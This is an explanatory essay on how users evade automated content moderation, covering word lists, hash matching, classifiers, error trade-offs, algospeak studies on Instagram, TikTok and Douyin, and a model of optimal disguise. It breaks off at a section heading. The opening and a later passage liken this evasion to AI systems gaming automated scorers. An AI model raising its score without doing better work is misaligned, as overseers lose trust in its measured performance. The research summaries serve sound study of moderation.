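# How people get past automated content moderation, how platforms respond, and what this suggests for AI training

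## How automated moderation decides, and who tries to get past it

Content moderation means deciding which posts may stay on an online platform, how many people see them and whether they may earn money. Large platforms receive far too many posts for people to read, so software makes most of these decisions, often before anyone has seen the post. A platform's automated tier is the set of checks that software applies before, or instead of, human review. These checks are cheap and fast, and each looks at a stand-in for what the platform cares about, such as a word that often turns up in bad posts, a resemblance to a banned picture or a score from a statistical model. People who want to get a post through can therefore change the stand-in without changing the substance. They respell words, use code words, split a message over several posts or alter an image, and platforms adjust their checks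 in response.

AI developers face a related problem when they train systems against automated scorers, as they often do to replace slower human judgment. A system's score can rise without its work getting any better. Moderation provides a long public record of what happens once many people have a reason to get around an automated judge.

### The path of one post

Suppose a drugs worker posts a short TikTok video that explains how to recognise an opioid overdose. It has a caption, two hashtags and a soundtrack. According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, software screens the video before it goes live, using keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. The filing gives no order for these checks, and some may well run at the same time, so this section begins with the simplest.

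A word list is a set of words or tags that a platform blocks, hides or demotes wherever they appear. The check compares the text of the caption and hashtags with the list, regardless of meaning. It treats "overdose" the same way in a warning as in a boast, and a dangerous caption passes if none of its words is on the list. TikTok uses its lists as a base for finding variations of banned text, and its staff add keywords as new kinds of harmful post appear. The company also blocks hashtags that have become overwhelmingly associated with violating posts, so an innocent word can become blocked because of how people have used it.

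Hash matching compares an upload's pictures and sound with a database of known prohibited items. Software reduces each image or clip to a short fingerprint, called a perceptual hash, which is designed to change little when the picture is slightly altered. If the new fingerprint is close enough to a stored one, the check treats the upload as a copy. TikTok takes lists of fingerprints of child abuse imagery from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of such material, and from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. It also keeps a bank of audio clips from earlier violations. Newly filmed footage, however vile, matches nothing in the database, so the overdose video passes this check too. A fingerprint also carries no information about purpose, so a news programme that replays a terrorist's video can match just as the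 terrorist's own upload would.

A trained classifier is a model that learned from labelled examples to score how likely a post is to break a rule. It compares the new post with patterns in posts that people have already judged, so it can flag a video that nobody has uploaded before. TikTok runs such models on pictures (to find weapons or hate symbols, for example), sound and text, and has begun to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. But the material a classifier scores may not show whether someone is a drugs worker or a dealer, even when this is obvious to a viewer who knows the channel. Classifiers also do worse on posts unlike their training examples, which is why disguised wording can get past them.

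Suppose the classifier gives the overdose video a middling score for promoting drugs. TikTok removes a video automatically only when confidence is high, mostly for clear-cut violations such as nudity. A less certain case goes to a human moderator, and a video with no sign of a violation goes live. TikTok can also leave a video up but make it ineligible for the For You feed, its stream of recommended videos, if it covers certain subjects, including drugs. YouTube's *Our Policies* explains that YouTube has one set of guidelines for what may stay on the site and another for what suits advertisers, so a video can be allowed and still lose its advertising income. If the overdose video goes live and becomes popular, it may still go to a moderator, because TikTok's software refers videos with many views for another look.

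### Why a platform cannot simply flag more

An automated check needs a threshold, which is the score, or for a fingerprint the distance, at which it acts. A platform may set several, such as a high score for removal and a lower one for referral to a person. Any threshold will produce both false positives, which are acceptable posts that the check flags, and false negatives, which are violating posts that it misses. Lowering the threshold for a classifier's score reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Raising the threshold for a fingerprint's distance has the same effect, because it lets looser matches count as copies.

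This trade-off is worse when violations are rare. If 0.1% of 100 million posts break a rule, there are 100,000 violations and 99.9 million acceptable posts. (allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that more than 42.2 billion videos were published on TikTok from April to June 2026, so 100 million is about five hours' worth.) A classifier that catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.5% of the acceptable posts would flag 90,000 violations and 499,500 acceptable posts, so fewer than one in six of its flags would be correct.

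Raising the threshold reduces wrongful flags but lets more violations through. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that a higher threshold catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 0.01% of acceptable posts.

| | No check at all | Threshold as above | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 0 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Violations missed | 100,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
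| Acceptable posts flagged | 0 | 499,500 | 9,990 |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | – | 15% | 86% |
| Share of all posts judged rightly (accuracy) | 99.90% | 99.49% | 99.95% |

In the bottom row, a platform that checks nothing is more accurate than one that catches nine violations in ten, because nearly every post follows the rules. Accuracy is therefore close to useless here. Precision is more informative, and so is recall, the share of violations that a check catches (90% and 60% in the two right-hand columns).

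The base rate in the example is realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 were of posts that violated its rules on adult nudity and sexual activity, and 0.20–0.21% were of posts that violated its rules on violent and graphic content. The shares of posts may differ somewhat from these shares of views. The same report estimates precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, which Meta measures by having people re-label a sample of the posts it acted on (*Precision*, 2025). To reach 91% precision while catching 90,000 violations, the classifier in the example could wrongly flag only about 8,900 acceptable posts, or one in 11,000.

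Facebook may manage this partly by letting a lot through. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the error figures that eight platforms filed under new European Union templates for the second half of 2025. Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.52. By its own figures, almost all of its automated systems' decisions were correct, but they missed about half of the violations. Instagram's recall was 0.73.

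Comparing platforms on these numbers is risky. TikTok reported an accuracy of 0.918, a precision of 0.976 and a recall of 0.938. If all three come from one sample, about 96% of the posts in it must have broken a rule, a far higher share than among everything people upload. YouTube reported a recall of 0.0015 for ordinary videos and 0.9996 for advertisements. These are so far apart that they probably measure different things.

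A small error rate can also hide a large number of errors. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people post on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives the counts behind that claim for July to September 2025: more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta had loosened some of its enforcement by then, and Social Media Today, a trade news site, pointed out that less enforcement will always produce fewer mistakes but also lets more harmful posts through.

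### How much of the work software does

TikTok removed about 188.3 million videos worldwide from April to June 2026, or about 0.4% of those published. Automated systems made 97.4% of the removals, the highest share so far, according to allAfrica. Based on figures in two IT-Online reports, that share had already risen from 87% in the last quarter of 2025 (152.6 million of 175.3 million) to almost 97% in the first quarter of 2026.

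Meanwhile, TikTok has fewer people to catch the mistakes. Its number of moderators for the EU fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Drecksler (2026), *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*. In that half-year it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok says people confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions there as correct in the second half of 2025, Social Media Today reported. If that rate held, the automated removals of early 2026 would still include more than two million mistakes.

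Automated flags led to 11.89 million of YouTube's roughly 12.14 million video removals in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*. That share, 98%, is close to TikTok's 97.4%, but a person may still make the decision after software flags a video. Platforms' own records can also be inconsistent. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their individual decisions in the EU's public database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions there as involving no automation, which the researchers call implausible because X made practically all of them on the day the post went up.

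All of these are shares of removals. A violating post that the software missed and nobody reported appears in none of them.

### Decisions that people can observe, and decisions they can't

Getting past a check takes some knowledge of it, and most users have only black-box access, meaning they can submit a post and see what happens to it. White-box access means knowing the inner workings, such as the entries on a word list, the fingerprinting method, or a classifier's parameters and thresholds. Someone with that knowledge can work out in advance which change would alter a decision, while someone with black-box access has to experiment. Ordinary users have even less information than the term "black-box" suggests, because a platform may tell them which rule a video broke but not how close it came to the threshold. They may therefore be unable to carry out an attack that works in a laboratory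 with white-box access.

Users can usually tell when a platform has removed their post. YouTube emails the creator and, except in privacy cases, offers an appeal, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. TikTok sends a notice in the app with the reason. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to tell the user and give its reasons, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*.

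Reduced visibility is much harder to notice. A TikTok creator whose video is ineligible for the For You feed can look up the reason and appeal, but only in an Analytics menu that users must first switch on. A creator who has never opened that menu sees only a low view count, which could also mean that viewers found the video dull.

Users call this shadow banning. The term used to mean letting a troublesome forum member go on posting but hiding the posts from everyone else, in the hope that he would get bored and leave. It now also covers demoting posts and leaving them out of search results. Platforms can also use word lists to block messages without telling the sender. On the Chinese messaging app WeChat, messages with certain political keywords appeared to the sender to have gone through but never reached the recipient.

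It can be sensible for a platform not to tell users about a moderation decision, because a spammer who believes his post is up has no reason to try another version. But a user moderated by mistake can't contest a decision she doesn't know about. On paper, European law gives users the right to challenge a platform's decisions, including shadow bans. In 2024 a Dutch user won a case in Amsterdam against Twitter, which had demoted his account without a proper statement of reasons. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. That is far above the error rates that platforms publish, but people presumably appeal when they think they have a case, so 30% can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions.

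### Who adapts

Spammers lose little when any one post is removed, so they can send thousands of variants to find one that gets through. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*, in figures online by March 2025, lists 1.25 billion comments removed in one quarter, about 82% of them spam or scams. Many platforms try to stop spammers before they post. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* that TikTok's American arm removed more than 14 million fake accounts and blocked nearly 65 million spam accounts at sign-up.

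Criminals use some of the same methods as spammers but have more money at stake, or more to fear. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, along with 10.9 million accounts tied to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and it describes these operations as increasingly sophisticated and industrial. In the last quarter of that year, Meta also sent NCMEC more than two million reports about child abuse imagery shared on its apps. People who share such files have a strong motive to defeat hash matching in particular, because its databases hold fingerprints of those files.

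Communities that promote harm, such as those that encourage eating disorders, have a different difficulty because their members need shared tags and vocabulary to find one another. Other members have to understand any disguise they use, and once it is common enough for newcomers to learn, moderators can learn it too.

Some creators, such as the drugs worker, a sex educator or someone describing their own recovery from an eating disorder, cover subjects that are permitted but sensitive. They are trying to avoid a false positive, or a silent loss of reach or income, and they often can't tell whether any check has affected them. When the drugs worker respells "overdose" and the video stays up, that is the result the platform's own rules call for. But a dealer can use the same spelling, and a word list can't distinguish between them.

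## Altered spellings and code words on Instagram, TikTok and Douyin

A word-list filter compares strings of characters, so anyone who knows or guesses that a word is listed can get past it by typing something else. The drugs worker who respells "overdose" has made a lexical variant, a respelling of a blocked word or tag that keeps its meaning. If the platform starts blocking that variant, she can try another, switch to a code word or leave the subject out of the text. Researchers have observed people doing all of these on Instagram, TikTok and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They have had less success finding out which words the platforms block, and the people disguising their words often don't know either.

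### From a respelling to no text at all

Instagram users changed the tag "thighgap", which circulates in communities that encourage eating disorders, to "thyghgapp". Anyone who knew the old tag could read the new one, but a filter looking for the exact original would miss it. The platform can add the new spelling to its list of moderated tags, but users can make 255 variants just by doubling one or more of the original tag's eight letters, and far more by replacing letters.

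A platform could instead match words loosely, for example by blocking every word within one letter of a listed word. Such a rule would catch TikTok users who write "grape" for "rape", but it would also block "grape" when it means the fruit, and every use of "drape", "tape" and "rate".

A code word is an ordinary or invented word, or an emoji, that stands in for a sensitive word, as "grape" does. Many code words look nothing like the original. On TikTok "accountant" can mean a sex worker and an ear of corn can mean porn, while anti-vaccination groups on Facebook have renamed themselves "dance party" or "dinner party". If a platform blocked the word "accountant", it would also block posts by real accountants. Readers can work out "thyghgapp" from its letters, but they have to learn the hidden meaning of "accountant" from someone or infer it from the rest of the video. In *Algospeak, Hiding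 in the Open* (2026), an experiment on language models, heavier disguise made terms harder both to detect and to understand.

People can also avoid a match with the word list by leaving out the listed words. A creator can make a gesture instead of naming a subject, or post a picture with no caption or tag. Fewer people see a post without a tag, because strangers can't find it by searching. It has to reach people through the account's followers, its profile or the platform's recommendations.

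### Where algospeak came from

Before social media, users of early online bulletin boards and games wrote leetspeak, which replaces letters with numbers ("leet" becomes "l337"), partly for fun and partly to mock newcomers. *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Chinese internet users coined many euphemisms decades ago to get round keyword censorship, which was particularly strict on politics. People on Chinese social media still coin them, for example by writing the Chinese for "narrow-necked bottle", which sounds much like Xi Jinping's name. Zhao adds that coded words, once a resistance tactic for a few people, are now routine on non-political subjects.

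"Algospeak" is wording changed so that people still understand it but automated moderation, real or imagined, does not flag it. The term dates from about 2021 and became widely known after Taylor Lorenz wrote about it in the *Washington Post* in April 2022. Some of the vocabulary is older than the term. On The 21st Show's *From ‘cool’ to ‘selfie’ to ‘slay’*, the linguist Adam Aleksic traces "unalive", a substitute for "kill" or "die", to a 2013 Spider-Man meme that TikTok's mental health community later took up.

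TELUS International's *Survey* (2022) asked 1,000 Americans about algospeak that August. Of these, 51% had seen it and 30% had used it. Among those aged 18 to 24, 41% had used it. TELUS International sells moderation services, so it had a commercial interest in finding a lot of evasion. The survey's definition also includes slang, deliberate typos and "The Vid" for COVID-19, which many people must have written as a joke, not to avoid a filter. The 30% is therefore better read as the share who use this kind of language than as the share who try to get past moderation.

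### Instagram's blocked tags

In February 2012 a *Huffington Post* article described blogs on Tumblr that promoted extreme thinness, and other publications joined in criticising the platforms. By May, Instagram, Pinterest and Tumblr had all announced measures against posts that promote eating disorders (Gerrard, 2018, *Beyond the hashtag*). Instagram stopped returning results for certain hashtags and put warnings on others. These measures mainly targeted tags, partly because software at the time was poor at recognising what a photograph was about.

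Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *#thyghgapp*, studied how users responded to Instagram's moderation of 17 tags. They collected 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found 672 lexical variants of the tags, about 40 for each. Engagement was 15–30% higher on the variants.

The study can't show whether the bans made things worse, because it is observational and has no comparison group, such as a similar community whose tags Instagram left alone. Zhao, summarising the study ten years later, writes that the communities that adopted these strategies "grew even stronger", but they might have done so without the bans.

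The higher engagement is compatible with a successful ban. People who took the trouble to learn a new spelling were probably the most committed members, and they may always have liked and commented more than the rest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a community has 20 committed members who each leave 12 comments a week and 80 casual members who each leave 9.5, for an average of 10. If a ban drives away all the casual members and changes nothing else, the average rises 20% to 12, while the total falls from 1,000 comments a week to 240. An increase in average engagement of the size that Chancellor and colleagues found could therefore come from a community that had shrunk by four-fifths. Instagram also had far more users in 2014 than in 2011, so posts under newer spellings had more potential readers than the early posts under the original tags.

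The hundreds of respellings of moderated tags are much stronger evidence of evasion than the engagement figures, because they would be hard to explain if nobody was trying to get round the moderation. People evidently managed to find one another under the new names, so the ban failed to end tagging on these subjects. The engagement figures can't show whether the ban increased harm, because they don't measure how many people joined or left or what happened to their health. Gerrard suspects that Instagram designed its tag moderation mainly to protect newcomers who might come across such posts in a search. A ban could do that reasonably well while hardly affecting existing members, who already followed one another.

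### Posts without tags

Chancellor and colleagues searched for tags, so they missed people who didn't use any. Gerrard found some of these people through a gap in Instagram's moderation. The platform limited searches for certain hashtags but still returned results when she searched for people, so she looked for accounts with eating-disorder terms in their names or biographies. She found 96 accounts, 74 of them public, and coded 1,612 of their posts. On Tumblr, she followed eating-disorder terms as topics, and the site then recommended blogs to her. She coded 20 posts from each of 50 blogs.

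Only 779 of the 2,612 posts (30%) had any hashtag. Members recognised one another by other signs, such as a list of starting, current and target weights in a biography, or a bleached-out style of photograph. Some wrote that they were "not pro-anything", which Gerrard reads as a message to moderators, and some named a back-up account. Several of these signs are ambiguous. Fitness accounts list weights with the same abbreviations, and often only the target weight suggests an eating disorder. Gerrard says it took her a long time to learn to read the signs, while a human moderator has a few seconds per post.

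She attributes the missing tags largely to fear of moderation. This is plausible, but she has no count from before 2012 to compare with, and people post untagged photographs on every subject. Her method may also have favoured accounts that didn't need tags, because she chose them for what their profiles said or because Tumblr was already recommending them. If people had abandoned tags mainly because platforms blocked them, tags should have been rarer on Instagram, which blocked searches, than on Tumblr, which displayed an offer of support and then returned results for every search. Instead, 35% of the Instagram posts had tags and only 22% of the Tumblr posts did, though users of the two sites may simply have had different habits.

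Whatever the users' motives, a check based only on hashtags would have missed the 70% of these posts that had none. The platforms' recommendations also made hashtags less necessary for finding such posts. Gerrard's research accounts didn't post, follow anyone or like anything, but after she browsed and saved some posts, Instagram began to suggest similar ones. Pinterest emailed her suggestions almost every day.

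### What TikTok creators say they are avoiding

Much of the evidence from TikTok comes from people who believe they are within the rules. In June 2022, Klug, Steen and Yurechko compiled 70 well-known algospeak terms from news stories and social media posts for *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (2023). They searched TikTok for each term, wrote to 198 creators whose videos used one, and interviewed 19 who agreed. The interviewees were aged 19 to 32 and had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers, and 16 were white. Their videos covered subjects including sex education, autism, books, pole dancing and comedy.

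The researchers left out videos that showed graphic nudity, violence or extremism. They report that every violation notice their interviewees had received was for harmless material, but this partly reflects whom they chose to interview. Their sample helps explain why a sex educator disguises her words, but it can't be used to estimate what proportion of disguised posts come from people like her.

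Many of the interviewees had started disguising words after a removal they thought was a mistake. TikTok took down an educational video about sexual assault for harassment or bullying after its creator wrote the word "harassment" in it. She said such videos stayed up when she partly masked the word. TikTok also repeatedly removed videos for hate speech in which a queer creator used an anti-gay slur in a reclaimed sense, so the creator replaced everything after the slur's first letter with a baguette emoji. If these accounts are right, TikTok was reacting to words regardless of how the speaker used them. Filtering by a word list always has this flaw, but a trained classifier that has learned to associate a word with abuse can make the same mistake. The creators had no way to tell which of the two had flagged their videos.

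Other creators received no notice. One posted a video about LGBTQ issues that got almost no views, then kept reposting it until it reached the For You feed on the eleventh attempt. The creator took this as proof that TikTok had been suppressing the video. It could also have been luck, since a recommendation system may treat two uploads of the same video very differently.

The creators based their theories of how TikTok's software works on these experiences. Most concluded that it scanned captions, hashtags and on-screen text for keywords. Several thought it also analyzed the sound, and a sex educator began whispering words such as "vulva". Others wrote "fake body" on videos of people in light clothing, believing the software would detect the label and classify the videos as free of nudity. The researchers see this last practice as a sign of the creators' skill with algorithms, but neither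 they nor the creators tested whether the label had any effect.

The creators thought algospeak generally worked, and one put its success rate at 90%. They also thought TikTok learned to detect altered spellings, so that "s3x" stopped being safe and they had to write "seggs". Several had moved on to emojis and gestures. Their account fits TikTok's statement that it uses its word lists to look for variations of banned text, but they were judging only from their own results.

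When the researchers searched TikTok for the 70 terms, all but three led to videos. The exceptions were two sound-alikes for suicide, including "sewer slide", and "ouid", for weed. For these, TikTok displayed a reminder of its guidelines or the number of a crisis helpline, so it had recognised the terms by June 2022. The searches don't show how TikTok treats a term in a new upload, however, and a helpline may well be the best result for someone searching for suicide under another name.

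Algospeak also made the creators' work worse. One complained of spending more time dodging "this little community guidelines bot" than making something helpful, and another called algospeak a "double-edged sword". Some said their audiences found the substitutes funny, but for six of the 19 this didn't make up for the frustration of having to use them. Algospeak also causes problems for viewers. In *Sexual violence and algospeak, or my case against grape*, mxeddie (2025) points out that survivors looking for support may not find a video that says "grape", and that people who have filtered out the subject may see it anyway.

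### Disguises with nothing to hide

Three of the creators suspected that people often blame shadow banning when a video just gets fewer views than they had hoped, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". *They Edited Out her Nip Nops* (Calhoun and Fawcett, 2023) found that disguised words on TikTok had also spread to posts at little risk of censorship, because users copy and vary one another's jokes. A respelling in such a post may be wordplay, a comment on censorship or a sign of which side the speaker is on. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) notes that some users also want only certain people to understand them.

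mxeddie reports on a survey of TikTok users that tried to separate these motives statistically. The subject of a post mattered most, and people disguised words mainly on subjects that they believed the platform moderated. For some groups, particularly Black users, the chance to be creative with language was a further reason. Belief in moderation therefore seems to be the main cause, but a count of disguised words will include some that nobody meant to hide.

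### Respelled captions on Chinese film recaps

Zhao's study is much larger than the interviews and is based on what creators did rather than how they explain it. It covers 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that retell film plots in Chinese. At least 73 of the channels also operate on Douyin, usually with a much bigger audience, so the creators probably make the videos for Douyin and repost them on YouTube. Zhao used YouTube because videos are easier to collect there.

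The captions in these videos are part of the picture, and the narrator reads them aloud. Creators often replace a Chinese character in the caption with one or more letters of its Pinyin spelling, the standard way of writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet. One caption, for example, had an "L" in place of the second character of the word for "elf" (*jing ling*). Viewers can still follow the caption because they hear the full word.

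Zhao used image-reading software to extract the captions and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to identify the altered words and infer the originals. Zhao then checked every pair and kept the clear ones, which left a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. About 80% of the channels altered at least one word, but only about 15% of the videos contained an alteration.

Even the words in the dictionary usually appeared in their normal form. Creators altered words about killing most often, at 5.5% of the time, followed by poison and drugs at 4.3%, weapons at 3.5% and death at 3.2%. Adding up all of Zhao's topics gives about 90,000 altered words out of 3.3 million, or 2.7%. The practice was concentrated in certain channels, with about 30% of channels altering more than a tenth of their listed words.

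These figures are a lower bound on algospeak in the videos, because Zhao counted only one technique and left out doubtful cases. Creators also split sensitive words, leave them out of the caption, or replace them with emojis and nicknames, such as "Uncle Hat" for the police. The figures may overstate how common algospeak is in Chinese video generally. Zhao chose film recaps because they contain a lot of text and violence, and expected to find less algospeak in videos about pets or education.

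Names of political leaders and LGBTQ subjects hardly appear in the dictionary. Zhao attributes this to creators avoiding these subjects completely because they expect severe penalties for mentioning them. If so, algospeak is most common on subjects people consider risky but still possible to mention, and its absence from a subject could mean either that people can discuss it freely or that everyone has stopped trying.

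### Rules that creators believe in

Zhao argues that creators respond to what they believe about moderation, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. For one piece of evidence, Zhao took a 5% sample of the captions, restored the altered words to their normal spelling and ran the text through Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky words before posting. Between them, the tools flagged only 61 of the 171 altered words (36%), so creators had disguised 110 words that neither tool flagged.

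Elsewhere, Cizhua raised 947 flags, and Check51 raised 3,116, on words that the creators had left unchanged. The two tools also often disagreed about how sensitive a word was and why. All this suggests that there is no list that everyone knows. The results don't show what Douyin blocks, because the tools also rely on guesses and their makers have a reason to flag too much. A word that neither tool flagged could still be on Douyin's list.

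Douyin says that much of the supposed list doesn't exist. Its vice president, Liang Li, said that the restrictions on wording apply to people selling goods, not to ordinary users. He dismissed the need for coded terms, such as *mi* ("rice") for "money", as a rumour spread by unofficial guides to the platform, and complained that Douyin had debunked such rumours before without much effect. The company also claims that it can recognise sensitive words when people alter them. If both claims are true, people gain nothing by disguising a word, because Douyin either permits the subject or recognises the disguise.

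Creators have some reason to doubt this, because Liang was speaking for the company and outsiders can't inspect its checks. Zhao couldn't establish whether Douyin, YouTube or any other platform demotes these words. A more direct test would be to post many pairs of videos that differ only in whether the captions are altered, and compare how many people the platform shows each version to. Neither Zhao nor the researchers who interviewed TikTok creators did this. Their work shows that people change their language without knowing the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are imaginary.

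At least one of the beliefs started from a real rule. Chinese advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", and authorities have penalised many online merchants for them. Douyin tells its sellers to avoid such words. Creators also disguise "first" and "most" in film retellings that sell nothing. Zhao counted more than 10,000 alterations of this kind, the third-largest number for any topic, although creators left these words unaltered 98% of the time.

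Some of the videos do contain advertising. In 498 of them, from 26 channels, the narrator breaks off from the plot to promote a product. Zhao expected these creators to be more careful, since they had more to lose, and tested this with a regression that allowed for the length of the captions, the channel's followers and likes on Douyin, and each channel's usual habits. The result went the other way. Videos with an advertisement had an alteration rate 1.26 percentage points lower than videos without one, and for the 189 most frequently altered words it was 3.11 points lower. (A sentence in the paper calls the second difference an increase, but the regression table gives it a minus sign.)

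The decrease did not extend to every topic. The table below compares videos that contained advertisements with others the same channels posted on the same day.

| Topic | Altered in videos with an advertisement | Altered in same-day videos without one |
|---|---|---|
| Poison and drugs | 2.56% | 5.41% |
| Police | 1.33% | 3.33% |
| "Most", "first" and similar | 3.02% | 2.21% |
| Blood | 3.40% | 2.91% |

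Creators disguised superlatives more often when they were advertising, as one would expect if they had the advertising law in mind. Zhao also counts blood among the subjects that platforms explicitly warn about. It is unclear why creators disguised words about drugs and the police less often in advertisements. Perhaps advertisers prefer easy-to-read captions, but Zhao didn't test this, and 498 videos is a small number to divide among so many topics. Starting to advertise doesn't seem to have changed a channel's general habits, since Zhao found no significant difference between the weeks before and after a channel's first advertisement.

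Creators who post the same video on several platforms tend to prepare it for the one they think is strictest. As a result, Chinese speakers watching YouTube abroad read captions written for Douyin, including disguised versions of words that Douyin says it allows.

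## How far a message can be disguised before readers lose it

A film narrator on Douyin can replace a character with a letter because viewers hear the full word anyway. Most people who disguise their words have no narration to make them clear. If the drugs worker writes "0verdose", nearly everyone will still understand her, but if she invents a code word, most viewers won't know what the video is about. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock describe this trade-off mathematically in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, and tested their description on seven language models. They have a malicious writer in mind, but the mathematics is the same for a creator trying to avoid a false positive.

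### The best amount of disguise

Let d be the amount of disguise in a message, such as the number of words that the writer has changed. Understandability, U(d), is the share of the intended readers who can recover the original meaning. Detectability, D(d), is the probability that the platform's check flags the message. Both fall as d rises. The writer needs readers to understand the message and the check to miss it, so she chooses the d that makes this product as large as possible:

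U(d) × (1 − D(d))

Automated moderation almost always flags an undisguised message. Disguise helps the message get through but makes it harder to understand, and at the extreme nobody understands it. Writers therefore usually do best with a moderate amount of disguise. Their need to be understood by readers limits how far they can go, and an AI system may not face that limit when developers train it against an automated scorer.

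The researchers expect both quantities to follow a logistic curve as disguise increases, starting near 1, falling fastest at one half and levelling off towards 0. The readers' curve passes one half at an amount of disguise b, and the detector's curve does so at c. Beyond b, most readers can no longer follow the message. The researchers use "modulation" to mean disguise, and call b the Majority Understandable Modulation.

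The calculation is simplest if both curves have the same steepness, k. With the logistic function s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)),

U(d) = s(k(b − d)) and 1 − D(d) = s(k(d − c)).

Adding a little disguise lowers the first factor and raises the second. Their product is largest where the percentage changes are equal in size, which is halfway between b and c if the curves are equally steep. Both factors then equal s(k(b − c)/2), so the largest product is the square of this value.

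The table shows this calculation for three cases, using invented numbers and k = 1.5. In the second case, the platform has a better detector. In the third, it has the original detector, but the readers belong to a close community that can follow heavier disguise.

| | Starting case | Better detector | Closer community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' midpoint, b | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Detector's midpoint, c | 2.7 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
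| Best amount of disguise, d | 3.35 | 4.35 | 4.35 |
| Share of readers who understand | 73% | 37% | 92% |
| Chance of getting past the check | 73% | 37% | 92% |
| Best product | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.85 |

In the starting case, an undisguised message would have only a 0.017 chance of success, so disguise makes success about 30 times as likely. In both of the other cases, the writer's best choice is to change 4.35 words, although she does far worse in one and far better in the other. Heavier disguise on a platform is therefore poor evidence of whether evasion is working.

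The researchers write that the best amount of disguise is typically just below the point where most readers can no longer understand the message. With these curves, it is below that point only if it takes less disguise to fool the detector than to confuse most readers. Against the better detector, the writer does best with a message most readers can't follow.

Because the formula multiplies two averages, it also fails to show that the kind of disguise can matter more than the amount. Suppose a writer has two disguises of equal strength. Every reader understands the first, but the detector always catches it. The second always gets past the detector, but nobody understands it. Averaged over the two, U and D are both 0.5 and their product is 0.25, yet neither disguise ever succeeds. The averages would be the same if one disguise was always understood and never caught, while the other was always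 caught and never understood, but a writer who picked the right one would then always succeed.

### What readers already know

The value of b depends on the audience as well as the message. The researchers draw on the psychologist Herbert Clark, who treats conversation as a joint activity that relies on common ground, the knowledge that participants know they share. In an example from *Audience design in meaning and reference* (Clark and Murphy, 1982), Anne mentions to Pierre the man he met yesterday. Pierre may have met a dozen people, but he knows Anne has heard about only one of them, Jacques, so she must mean him. A stranger who overheard them would not know who the man was.

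Clark distinguishes addressees, for whom a message is meant, from bystanders, who may also hear it. Algospeak is unusual because the bystander is software. A traditional cipher, by contrast, is meant to stop people from reading a message, though a machine with the key can read it easily.

In conversation, Pierre could also have asked which man she meant. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how speakers and listeners repair, expand or replace a phrase until both accept it, while trying to keep their joint effort low. Someone scrolling through short videos has little reason to make that effort and can move on. A creator who wants to reach strangers therefore can't disguise a message as heavily as a group whose members already share a code.

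Common ground can also work against a writer, since a message succeeds in the model once readers understand it, whether or not they believe it. *Beyond Algorithmic Detection* (Agarwal and Falade, 2026) studied coded harmful language in Reddit discussions of climate change and estimated that an expert audience reduced the harm from posts that misused scientific jargon by 16.5%. However, a language model scored the harm, so the figure doesn't directly measure how readers reacted.

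A board game shows more directly how much depends on shared associations. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) adapts the game to test language models. Two partners, Alice and Bob, share four secret keywords, such as "thunder". Alice gives public hints, which Bob must match to the right keywords, while an opponent, Eve, tries to do the same without having seen the keywords. Alice's hints must be clear enough for Bob to match but obscure enough that Eve cannot.

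The researchers also wrote simple programs that choose and interpret hints using a stored record of how closely words are related. Two programs with the same record played very well together, even when the hints were obscure. When their records differed and Alice could choose from more than 128 hints per keyword, most games ended in misunderstanding. Language models played worse than both these programs and people, although the researchers collected only ten games from human teams.

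Eve gets better at guessing as the game goes on. If Alice has used "lightning" and later "Zeus" as hints for the same keyword, Eve can guess that the next hint about storms refers to it too, even though she has never seen the keyword itself, "thunder". *Blow the Dog Whistle* (2021), a Chinese dataset of code words, has an insider task, in which a model gets the hidden words, and an outsider task, in which it gets only the record of earlier rounds, like Eve.

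Code words on a public platform have the same weakness as Alice's hints, because every post that uses one gives moderators another clue to its meaning. The model of Fillies, Robertson and Hancock describes a single moment, so it leaves this out. Repeated use probably raises both b and c, as readers and platforms learn the word.

### Seven disguises and seven language models

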